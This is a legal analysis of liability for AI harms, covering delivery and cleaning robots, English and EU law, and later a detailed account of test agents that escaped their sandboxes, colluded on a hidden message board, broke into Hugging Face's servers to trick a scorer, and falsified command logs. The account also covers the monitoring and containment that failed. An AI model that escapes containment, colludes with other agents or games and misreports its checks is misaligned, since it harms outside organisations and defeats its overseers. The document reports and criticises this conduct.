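Under the present law, the chain saves £210,000 by switching to machines, although one more customer gets hurt each year. If it had to pay for injuries caused by the machines' driving, as it does for those caused by its employees' driving, switching would instead cost it £30,000. Machines that injured only one customer a year would reduce its total cost to £330,000, so the chain would have good reason to buy them.

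To achieve this, Burton and colleagues propose a statutory form of vicarious liability. Legislators would treat the machine as if it were a person, but only to make its user liable. This attributed duty resembles Huberman's and avoids the problem with electronic persons because the machine gets no rights or property. The second customer would win by proving that a careful driver would not have hit her.

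They think strengthening her claim against the manufacturer would not be enough, because the supermarket would still avoid liability by replacing its staff with machines. A supermarket can choose another supplier, keep the machine in its cupboard until the shop closes, or insist that the manufacturer reimburse it for claims, even though it did not write the faulty software and cannot repair it. A national chain could probably get a manufacturer to agree to reimbursement, but a corner shop probably could not. The corner shop may also be unable to pay a large award, since Britain does not generally require businesses to insure against injuring their customers.

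### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The experts they consulted included Ryan Abbott, who proposed the "reasonable computer" standard. The statement does not bind any court, but few AI cases have reached English judges, and Pinsent Masons expects it to influence them, in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

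The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous", by which it means systems whose outputs are hard to predict from their inputs, whose reasoning is opaque and whose users have limited control over them. The supermarket's machine fits that description. The taskforce also agrees with Burton and colleagues that because AI has no legal personality, nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. An employer is still vicariously liable for employees who use AI carelessly. If the machine had warned the duty manager about the aisle and he had ignored the warning, the second customer would be in the same position as the first.

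#### Duties along the supply chain

Companies that buy AI from one another will mostly settle by contract who pays. A shopper injured by a cleaning machine has no such contract, so she must rely on a negligence claim, and the taskforce thinks a party is less likely to owe her a duty of care the further it is from the injury. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user is likely to be liable, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

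A&O Shearman's *AI liability* gives the taskforce's example of software that helps radiologists read scans. The software's developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make harmful errors that a radiologist would struggle to detect. The manufacturer of a floor cleaner is in a similar position because it knows where its machine will work and that people will be there. If the manufacturer built the machine's vision on another company's general-purpose model, that company would be much harder to sue.

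The taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has already been sending out updates to deal with risks. The second customer could therefore use the manufacturer's updates as evidence that the manufacturer had accepted continuing responsibility for the machine. A&O Shearman's lawyers see little danger that this approach would punish conscientious companies, because a developer that stops sending updates makes injuries more likely and looks careless if a court finds that it owed a duty anyway.

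#### Duties that nobody can hand over

Some duties are non-delegable, so whoever owes them stays liable even after giving the work to someone else. A hospital owes such a duty to its patients, and an employer owes its workers a safe system of work. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from an outside company. If the tool is faulty and a patient is harmed, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. It could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

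According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce added this analysis after consulting on a draft. The analysis closes part of the liability gap without new legislation, but unevenly. If the cleaning machine had broken the hip of an employee stacking the shelf, she could have relied on her employer's non-delegable duty. The customer crouching beside her would probably have had to prove negligence or a product defect. It is hard to see why the supermarket should answer for the machine to its employee but not to its customer.

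#### More autonomy, more exposure

The taskforce considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes while acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends largely on how capable and autonomous the system is, and on how much supervision it had or should have had. Pinsent Masons concludes that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable.

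That reading needs some care because the passage in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) is about causation, specifically whether something that happened after a defendant's carelessness relieves the defendant of liability. A criminal who stabs someone usually breaks the chain of causation between the knife's manufacturer and the wound. The taskforce compares an autonomous AI to a child instead. If a man carelessly leaves a loaded air rifle where a six-year-old can reach it, the child's decision to pull the trigger does not excuse him. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer of the cleaning machine cannot defend itself on the ground that the machine chose its own route. This reasoning applies only once carelessness has been shown, so the second customer must still show that somebody at the manufacturer or the supermarket was careless.

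Mandagere reports that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. Freshfields quotes the taskforce as concluding that, unless someone was at fault or strict liability applies, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means on the victim. A&O Shearman adds that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at the highest levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. Although greater autonomy makes it easier to foresee that a machine will do something unexpected, it also makes it harder to identify what a careful engineer would have done about it.

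#### Proving what caused the harm

An opaque machine can also make it hard to prove that anyone's carelessness caused the injury. The taskforce suggests several ways for courts to help the victim:

- If the defendant should have kept records and did not, the court can treat her evidence generously and the defendant's critically.
- Experts can run the software again with different inputs or safeguards and see whether the result changes.
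- If several companies' breaches combined to cause the harm, she may need to show only that a particular company's breach contributed materially to it.
- If science cannot establish what would have happened otherwise, a court might accept that the breach materially increased the risk. The House of Lords did this in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002) for workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos.

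The second customer would hardly need *Fairchild*, because an expert could load the machine's previous software, put a crouching dummy in the aisle and see whether the machine stops. Machines that work in public are often easier to investigate in this way than people, provided the manufacturer has kept the old software and the logs.

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the taskforce's overall conclusion that English law can deal with AI without a special liability regime. This does not necessarily conflict with Burton and colleagues' call for a new statute, because Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the legal statement, told the Law Gazette that his team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. He also acknowledged that people had asked about harm that results from reasonable and careful deployment. A legal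 system can resolve every case and still leave some injured people, such as the second customer, without compensation.

### Whom each rule makes careful

Legislators who want a different outcome for the injured person can choose among several rules, which differ in who they give a financial reason to be careful and in how much that person would have to prove.

| Rule | Who has the strongest reason to take care | What the customer must prove |
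|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Anyone a court might find careless | That someone owed her a duty and fell short, and that this foreseeably caused her injury |
| Negligence with relaxed foreseeability | The developer | The same, but the judge accepts from the start that such machines can injure people |
| Vicarious liability for deployers | The company using the machine | That the machine's conduct would have been careless in a person |
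| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | That a defect caused her injury |
| Insurance that pays first | The owner, through premiums, and the manufacturer if the insurer sues it | That an insured machine caused her injury while working by itself |
| Residual manufacturer liability | The operator and the victim, and the manufacturer for all other accidents | That the machine caused her injury |

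#### Relaxed foreseeability

Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, would keep negligence but make one part of it easier for victims in the United States. American courts can consider at three points whether harm was foreseeable: when a judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, when a jury decides whether the defendant was careless, and when the jury decides whether the injury was too remote from the carelessness. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends before a jury hears it.

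Abungu gives the example of an AI agent that runs the devices in a woman's home. While she is asleep, it turns on the electric stove, which sets fire to something nearby, and the fire burns her. The developer might argue that nobody could have predicted this sequence of events. Abungu thinks a judge should ask only whether such agents can foreseeably injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended), and should answer yes. The jury would still examine the facts closely at the two later stages. His proposal covers only physical or mental injury caused by agents that work with little or no oversight.

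Abungu's justification is that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simpler models, such as decision trees, whose workings people can follow. They prefer deep learning because it is more accurate, and they prefer to give the system a goal and let it work out how to reach it because this saves them from specifying every step. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices", and thinks it unfair for a company to escape liability because its system is unpredictable when the company chose to make it so. He considers the objection that AI companies spend heavily on making their models easier to understand, but answers that they mostly do this afterwards, as a repair, having put performance first.

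The argument is weaker where no transparent design would work. A decision tree cannot reliably recognise a crouching person in a camera image, so the manufacturer had to choose between an opaque machine and no machine, though it still chose to sell the opaque one. The larger limitation is that relaxing the duty element would help few people in practice, because defendants seldom contest it, as Choi observes. The second customer's main problem would still be proving that the manufacturer tested its update carelessly.

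In California, Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused it autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that other people were at fault. The law therefore adopts the point that the taskforce makes with its comparison to a child, but victims must still prove carelessness.

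The European Commission tried to make that proof easier. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did. It would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Governments could not agree on the directive, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

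#### Strict product liability

The European Union did reform strict liability. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new Product Liability Directive into national law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?*, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It would suit the second customer very well:

- Software counts as a product, including AI systems and however the customer receives it.
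- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update that safety required.
- A court judging whether a product is defective takes account of its ability to go on learning.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely.

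If the accident had happened in a supermarket in Lyon and the machine had gone on sale in January 2027, the manufacturer could no longer use the faulty update as a defence. If the machine had gone on sale a few months earlier, the old rules would apply. The customer would still have to show a defect, or enough for the court to presume one, so the directive does not make manufacturers pay for every accident. Manufacturers can also still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, unless a member state removes that defence.

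British law still follows the European directive of 1985 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The Law Commission considers the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", according to Wiggin's *Product Liability*, and has been consulting on reform. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to keep the existing defences but update them for digital products. It would also restart the final deadline for claims whenever a producer substantially modifies a product. Osborne Clarke expects final recommendations in October 2027, so British victims will probably have weaker claims than French or German victims for several years.

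#### The objection about safer machines

Abbott objects that strict liability for manufacturers discourages companies from replacing people with safer machines. Burton and colleagues have a similar worry, and warn legislators against giving people injured by machines legal claims that people injured by other people do not have.

The objection is sound, but it applies to fewer machines than it seems to. Suppose people doing a job cause *h* injuries a year, a share *c* of them through carelessness, and machines doing the same job would cause *m*. People and their employers pay for *c* × *h* injuries, and the machines' manufacturer pays for *m*. Strict liability puts a safer machine at a disadvantage only if

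c × h < m < h

In the earlier example, a city's human drivers injure 100 people a year, half of them through carelessness. The range runs from 50 to 100 injuries, so robotaxis that injure 60 people fall inside it. If robotaxis injured 18 people, matching the 82% reduction Waymo reports, their company would pay for 32 fewer injuries than the drivers, who pay only for the 50 they cause carelessly. So strict liability would not threaten a robotaxi company with a record like Waymo's.

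A machine in the disadvantaged range may still be worth having, because it would prevent injuries now and might cause far fewer in a few years. Its manufacturer can still attract buyers in other ways, above all by reducing what they spend on wages. Strict liability also gives the manufacturer a reason to find precautions that no court would have thought to demand, because it saves money on each injury it prevents, whether or not it would have been at fault.

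Legislators can remove the disadvantage that strict liability creates for machines by applying it to people too. In Germany the keeper of an ordinary car is generally liable to the people it injures, even if the driver was careful, so a strictly liable robotaxi competes with human-driven cars on equal terms. Negligence law can also encourage the use of safer machines. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks a radiologist could be negligent for failing to use an AI system that would have detected a patient's cancer, if competent colleagues would have used one.

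#### Insurance that pays first

Britain already has a more generous rule for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an authorised vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to identify a defect or a careless engineer. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It pays less if the victim was partly to blame, and it can refuse or recover some payments if the policyholder tampered with the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

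The great merit of this rule is that the victim is paid first, and two companies that can afford experts settle the technical dispute afterwards. The rule can also make people more careful, because an insurer that covers thousands of vehicles will learn which models crash most and can charge their owners more. The effect on manufacturers is less certain. If a defence in the 1987 Act defeats the insurer's claim against a manufacturer, the insurer and its customers bear the cost, and the manufacturer is affected only when buyers notice the premiums.

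Burton and colleagues call the Act an ad hoc solution because it doesn't cover people injured by other autonomous machines. It also goes further than a technology-neutral rule would. A pedestrian who runs in front of a careful human driver usually gets nothing, but one injured by a faultless self-driving car may have a claim, reduced for her own carelessness. Few cases have tested the rule, since Britain's full framework for authorising such vehicles is not due until late 2027. Extending it to floor-cleaning and delivery robots would mean requiring their owners to buy insurance, a much smaller change than creating a new kind of legal person.

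#### Residual manufacturer liability

In two 2022 papers, "Liability for Robots I" and "Liability for Robots II", Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi proposed that operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence. The manufacturer would pay for the rest, including accidents in which everyone took reasonable care. The manufacturer of the linen robot that broke a patient's ankle would therefore have to pay, since nobody was careless.

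The economic reasoning is that each party should bear the risks it can reduce. An operator can keep a machine's sensors clean but cannot redesign its software. If operators had to pay for unavoidable accidents, they would want safer machines but could not easily judge which ones were safer. If manufacturers pay instead, operators can compare prices that include the cost of those accidents. Suppose one model of floor cleaner injures someone once in 100 years of use despite everyone's care. At £80,000 an injury, that costs its manufacturer an average of £800 a year. A rival costs £500 a year more to make but injures someone once in 500 years, which costs £160 a year. Once each manufacturer adds its liability to its price, the safer model is £140 a year cheaper. Guerra and her co-authors expect these price differences to drive unsafe machines out of the market. They also expect operators to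 use risky machines less because of the higher price.

A supermarket does not escape the cost of its machines' accidents if the price it pays for them includes that cost, which answers part of Burton and colleagues' case for making deployers liable. This argument is weaker when the price does not vary with use. A supermarket that has bought a machine outright saves nothing by cleaning at night instead of at five in the afternoon, unless a court would find it negligent to clean at the busier time.

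The rule also gives manufacturers a strong reason to blame operators, because a manufacturer that can show an operator was careless no longer has to pay. Manufacturers would profit from making the operator a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A company could send the duty manager a stream of vague alerts, then argue that he neglected the one that mattered. To prevent this, courts would have to ask whether a reasonable person in his position could have acted in time, and divide the damages if both sides were at fault, as the jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. When nobody is supervising the machine, there are fewer people to blame and the manufacturer pays more of the damages. This seems right, since the manufacturer is selling the machine's ability to work unsupervised.

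### Why one rule may not fit every harm

The American tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in 2026 that a single liability rule may not fit every harm that AI causes. The supermarket example makes the problem look simpler than it is. A person used to do the same job, so a court can compare the machine with the driver it replaced, and tech neutrality has a clear meaning in that case.

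Some systems do work that no employee did before. Mandagere describes *Raine v OpenAI*, an ongoing California case in which the claimants allege that ChatGPT contributed to a user's suicide and that OpenAI owed him a duty to protect vulnerable users. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. No employee ever held private conversations with millions of people at once, so vicarious liability offers no obvious comparison. Under strict liability, a court would also have to separate the harm ChatGPT caused from the distress the user already felt. The useful question is probably what safeguards OpenAI should have built, which negligence law is designed to address.

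Abungu imagines a hospital scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In England his family would have a good claim against the hospital because of its non-delegable duty, whatever the legal status of the software. Insurance that pays first would suit this case badly. The cause is clear when a floor cleaner collides with someone, but patients on a waiting list die even when the scheduling is perfect, so someone would have to work out which deaths the agent caused before any insurer could pay.

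The case for a stricter rule than negligence is therefore strongest for machines that move among people. The injury is physical, its immediate cause is obvious and the victim usually had no say in whether to take the risk. If the deployer were liable for the machine's driving, had compulsory insurance and could claim against the manufacturer afterwards, the second customer would receive her £80,000 as promptly as the first. This rule would also give the supermarket a reason to wait until closing time before sending out the machine.

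## AI agents on computer networks

When an AI agent goes wrong on a computer network, the result is usually lost money, lost time or exposed data rather than physical injury, and the agent may have been working for hours before anyone checks on it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. Judges developed the duty of care largely around physical injury, so it is unclear how much of it applies to these agents.

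### Why bodily injury comes first

Negligence law protects people against injury and property damage more readily than against purely financial loss. The Restatement's general rule, for example, covers conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. If a claimant has lost only money, courts usually need a further reason to recognise a duty, such as that a professional adviser took responsibility for the claimant's affairs.

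In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), an English case, workmen carelessly dug through a cable and cut off the electricity to a steelworks. The owner recovered £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on it. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have made from four more batches if the power had stayed on, although the same carelessness caused that loss.

One reason for this rule is that physical damage is usually limited. A severed cable can spoil only the metal in the furnace, but lost trade can affect customers, suppliers and everyone who depends on them. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 against liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Another reason is that businesses can insure against interruptions or allocate the risk by contract. Agents strengthen the first reason, because one fault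 in widely used software could interrupt thousands of businesses in an afternoon. The second reason applies less well to agents, since Hugging Face, for example, could hardly have negotiated with OpenAI over a test it did not know about.

Laws against hacking fill part of the gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and anyone who loses at least $5,000 as a result can sue, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright. But no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a person telling it to, according to law firms cited by The Indian Express. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore be unable to recover its losses under either negligence law or the hacking statute. Negligence does not require intent, but it often excludes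 financial loss, and the company may not be able to prove the intent that the statute requires.

### How a network fault reaches a patient

Some network faults harm people. In June 2024 criminals attacked the computer systems of Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals. One of the hospital trusts later confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption, and that a long wait for a test result had contributed to the death.

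An agent can cause an outage without any criminal purpose. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an internal software service so heavily that it stopped working, according to a technical report by the company. OpenAI lost only a research tool, but a hospital whose laboratory system failed the same way could be unable to match blood for a transfusion. An agent that handles unpaid accounts for an electricity company could cut off power to a house where someone depends on an oxygen machine.

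An agent's error in medical records can harm a patient weeks later. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to merge duplicate records. It merges the files of two women with the same name and date of birth, and the combined file omits one woman's penicillin allergy. Six weeks later a nurse checks the file, sees no allergy and gives her penicillin.

The clinic plainly owes this patient a duty of care, and her injury is physical. The delay makes causation harder to prove, since several people may have edited the file in those six weeks. It also means that the agent's software had no injured or endangered person to detect when it made the mistake. An agent on an unfamiliar server is in a similar position, because there may be nothing on the server to show that a hospital relies on it.

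A duty that applied only when someone was visibly in danger would come too late. Traffic law deals with a similar problem by forbidding drivers to run a red light even when the junction looks empty. The sensible equivalent for agents is a rule against entering systems or changing records without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolated computers called sandboxes to contain them, but the containment failed. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July, in an update to its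 first disclosure, that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The attack did not improve their scores, because they were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make.

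OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Those who led the July response did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym evaluation | On-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the run |
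| 4–5 July | The overloaded service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI closed the known weaknesses and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained them |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs and told Hugging Face |

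Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but the company did not know which model the system used. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. It fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) says that OpenAI learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

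OpenAI afterwards paused some training, isolated its test computers more strictly and required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. This monitoring uses software to check the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false.

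The outside investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with it covered only the agents' behaviour, so they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the extent of the damage. Most of the evidence about the company's conduct therefore comes from the company itself, though it is easier to believe because it reflects fairly badly on OpenAI.

### Other break-ins in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April. The first breach happened at least three months before the announcement. The Indian Express reports that several law firms have told their clients that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic raise questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It does not report who noticed Anthropic's breaches or what the company changed. Meta also said that one of its models had hacked another company during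 a test, and blamed a contractor's misconfiguration.

The incident most closely related to medical care involved an Australian government website containing health information. Dickinson Wright reports that agents "went after" the site, but doesn't say who noticed, how long the incident lasted or whether the agents opened any records. The firm also mentions attempted hacks of two US government bodies and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

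None of these accounts reports a bodily injury. That is partly luck, because the agents were looking for test answers and happened to find them on a website for AI researchers.

### How an agent differs from a vehicle

A company can confine a robotaxi to its operational design domain. The nearest equivalent for an agent under test is a sandbox. A robotaxi does not search for a way out, but OpenAI's agents had been probing their boundaries since May, so engineers have to design a sandbox to withstand the agent inside it. Once an agent is in commercial use, its domain is everything its credentials let it access, and customers give it credentials so that it can get more done.

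Stopping is also more complicated for an agent than for a robotaxi, which can usually pull over. An agent that stops halfway through merging patient records may leave them worse than before. Stopping OpenAI's agents on 12 July would not have removed the access they had gained or the credentials they had shared. A minimal risk condition for an agent would probably have to include giving up its access and leaving a list of everything it changed. But this difficulty does not excuse the decision of 27 June, because nobody outside OpenAI depended on the evaluation and the only loss from stopping it would have been research time.

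Agents also act faster than people can review their actions. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 140 hours to review an attack that lasted a weekend. If the events were spread evenly over 60 hours, even OpenAI's 30-minute limit would allow about 140 more. Hugging Face used AI systems to analyse the log within hours, which suggests that other software will mostly have to do the continuous supervision of agents. People can still decide what that software should look for and when it should stop a run.

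Delegation makes it harder to know who authorised what. In its reasoning, one agent described running code on Hugging Face's systems as unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first continued as if someone in charge had approved. An employee normally knows whether the person giving an order is her manager. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center warns that a task may pass through thousands of subagents, leaving a chain of decisions that no person can easily reconstruct.

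The break-in also exposed a weakness in as-needed supervision that the school bus cases did not. Waymo's cars failed to request help when their software misjudged the situation, so better perception could prevent some of those failures. Some of OpenAI's agents recognized that the attack was wrong but alerted no one. One wrote "clearly unethical. We won't" and took no part. METR's search found only three to six cases in which agents even briefly considered telling a human, according to Platformer. A company that relies on agents to call for help therefore has to train and test them to report wrongdoing by other agents as well as their own uncertainty.

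### Who was careless

A literal duty of care is more plausible for agents that can explain why an attack is wrong than for a car. But most of the agents involved ran on the same model, which produced both refusals and enthusiastic participation, and one message was enough to reverse an objection. It is also unclear whether the duty would fall on a single agent, which exists only until its task ends, on the model behind it, or on the group of 700. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the attack, which protected other people but did not make the model accountable to Hugging Face.

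Under the attributed duty, a court could easily find that the agents' conduct fell below the standard expected of a person, because a human security tester who broke into another company to find out how her employer would mark an exercise would have no defence. The court would still have to decide whether the duty covers Hugging Face's losses. The costs of staff time and outside investigators are financial losses, and courts have disagreed about whether damage to data counts as damage to property. If the same conduct had delayed a blood test and killed someone, the type of loss would not be an obstacle.

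The evidence bears most directly on the human duty. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring on many training runs but not on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though this is probably generous because it improved its monitoring after it knew what had happened. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had a reason to leave those out, since they could have hidden the abilities it wanted to measure, but it could have monitored the model without restraining it.

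The design of the test also contributed to the attack. It had 898 exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. A careful employer would have expected trouble from giving people impossible tasks and rewarding only success, and similar cheating by AI systems was already well known. OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible.

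After the alerts of May and June, OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that the breach was unforeseeable, especially as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. No court has found OpenAI negligent, though, and Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue.

### The Reasonable Agent standard

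Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. Roughly, the standard would require an agent to check its plans against its limits (constraint verification), make clear how reliable its information is (epistemic transparency), confirm important steps while working (runtime grounding) and leave records that investigators can use (forensic logging).

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had authorised the agent to arrange access, but not to commit him to a large payment. A confirmation step would have let him review the offer in the morning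 before the agent accepted it.

Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where an agent departed from what its user had authorised. Yao compares an agent that drifted away without checking to an employee on a "frolic", a personal excursion for which an employer is not vicariously liable. Under this analogy and strict product liability, which Yao also draws on, responsibility would tend to shift from the user to the developer. The law firm Dickinson Wright, by contrast, argues that a user cannot claim that a program went off on a frolic, because the Restatement of agency law treats the program as its user's instrument.

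Yao's approach fits the Heyneman case better than the Hugging Face case. In the latter, OpenAI was both developer and user, so responsibility could not shift from one to the other, and Hugging Face had authorised nothing. Logs can also be unreliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded result of a command, although the investigators found these attempts easy to notice. Forensic logging is useful only if the developer keeps a copy that agents cannot alter.

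Confirmation also requires people to review requests. If 1,200 agents each requested approval once an hour and each request took two minutes, reviewing them would occupy 40 people on average. Most would see so many routine requests that they would stop reading them carefully before approving them. An agent should therefore request approval only for serious steps, such as large payments, deletions and access to someone else's system.

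### Kolt's principals and agents

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the economics and law of delegation, in which a principal gives work to an agent. His example is a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent will have information the user lacks, will have to choose its own methods and may pass work to others. Employers face the same problems with staff, which they manage through incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well on software that operates at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and to support liability for the harm they cause.

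The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this. Human monitoring failed on 27 June because the staff who investigated the alert let the run continue. OpenAI's later tests suggest that automatic monitoring can keep up with agents, at least while models write out their reasoning honestly.

The comparison with delegation is less helpful for explaining what an agent owes to strangers. An agent that doubled its user's money by defrauding customers could still be loyal to that user. Loyalty can therefore conflict with a duty of care, and the people who most need that duty often did not hire the agent.

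### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain borrow from medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can answer for them:

| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of people have modified |
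| **High risk** | Pit bull, such as a self-driving car | Wolf, such as a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Owners would be responsible for AI systems classed as "Pomeranians" or "pit bulls", with closer regulation of the "pit bulls". Regulators would keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous, and each such system would carry a digital "dog tag" identifying its owner and permissions.

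The Hugging Face break-in looks more like a pit bull's escape than the wolf scenario, which is how Harvard Magazine treats it, because the agents belonged to a company that could stop them and pay for the damage. Calling them wolves would suggest that nobody was responsible. Under an old common-law rule, a dog's keeper was strictly liable once he knew the dog was dangerous. By that analogy, what OpenAI's staff saw in May and June would count heavily against the company, even without proof that its later precautions were careless.

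If the agents had carried dog tags, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents it was fighting, perhaps days before OpenAI made the connection. But an agent that evades other controls might also remove or forge its tag, so websites would need a reliable way to verify tags and refuse agents without one. For agents that nobody can trace to a person, Weinstock suggests liability like a corporation's, supported by insurance pools or compensation funds. The funds would help victims, but giving the agent corporate status would add little, for the same reasons that count against electronic persons.

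### Criminal liability and the small print

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would expose companies that build or run agents to civil and criminal liability when those agents hack other people's systems. Congress had not passed it by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright published its article. Meanwhile, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's existing computer access law, and Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

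Civil liability for break-ins by AI agents would close the gap between negligence and the hacking statute, and would give companies a reason to stop a suspicious run early. Criminal liability needs more caution. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at a panel in Washington on 13 October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. They are right, because an agent's pursuit of a goal is poor evidence of what its developers wanted.

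Some criminal laws require only recklessness, which usually means knowing about a serious risk and unreasonably taking it. That would be a fairer test for agents. Applying it to OpenAI would require finding out what particular people knew. Staff saw an alert on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response in early July did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. Charging the on-call employee who let the run continue could repeat the mistake at Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the operator. A company might also discourage internal reports if it feared they would prove it knew about a risk, so any such law should reward companies that report problems promptly.

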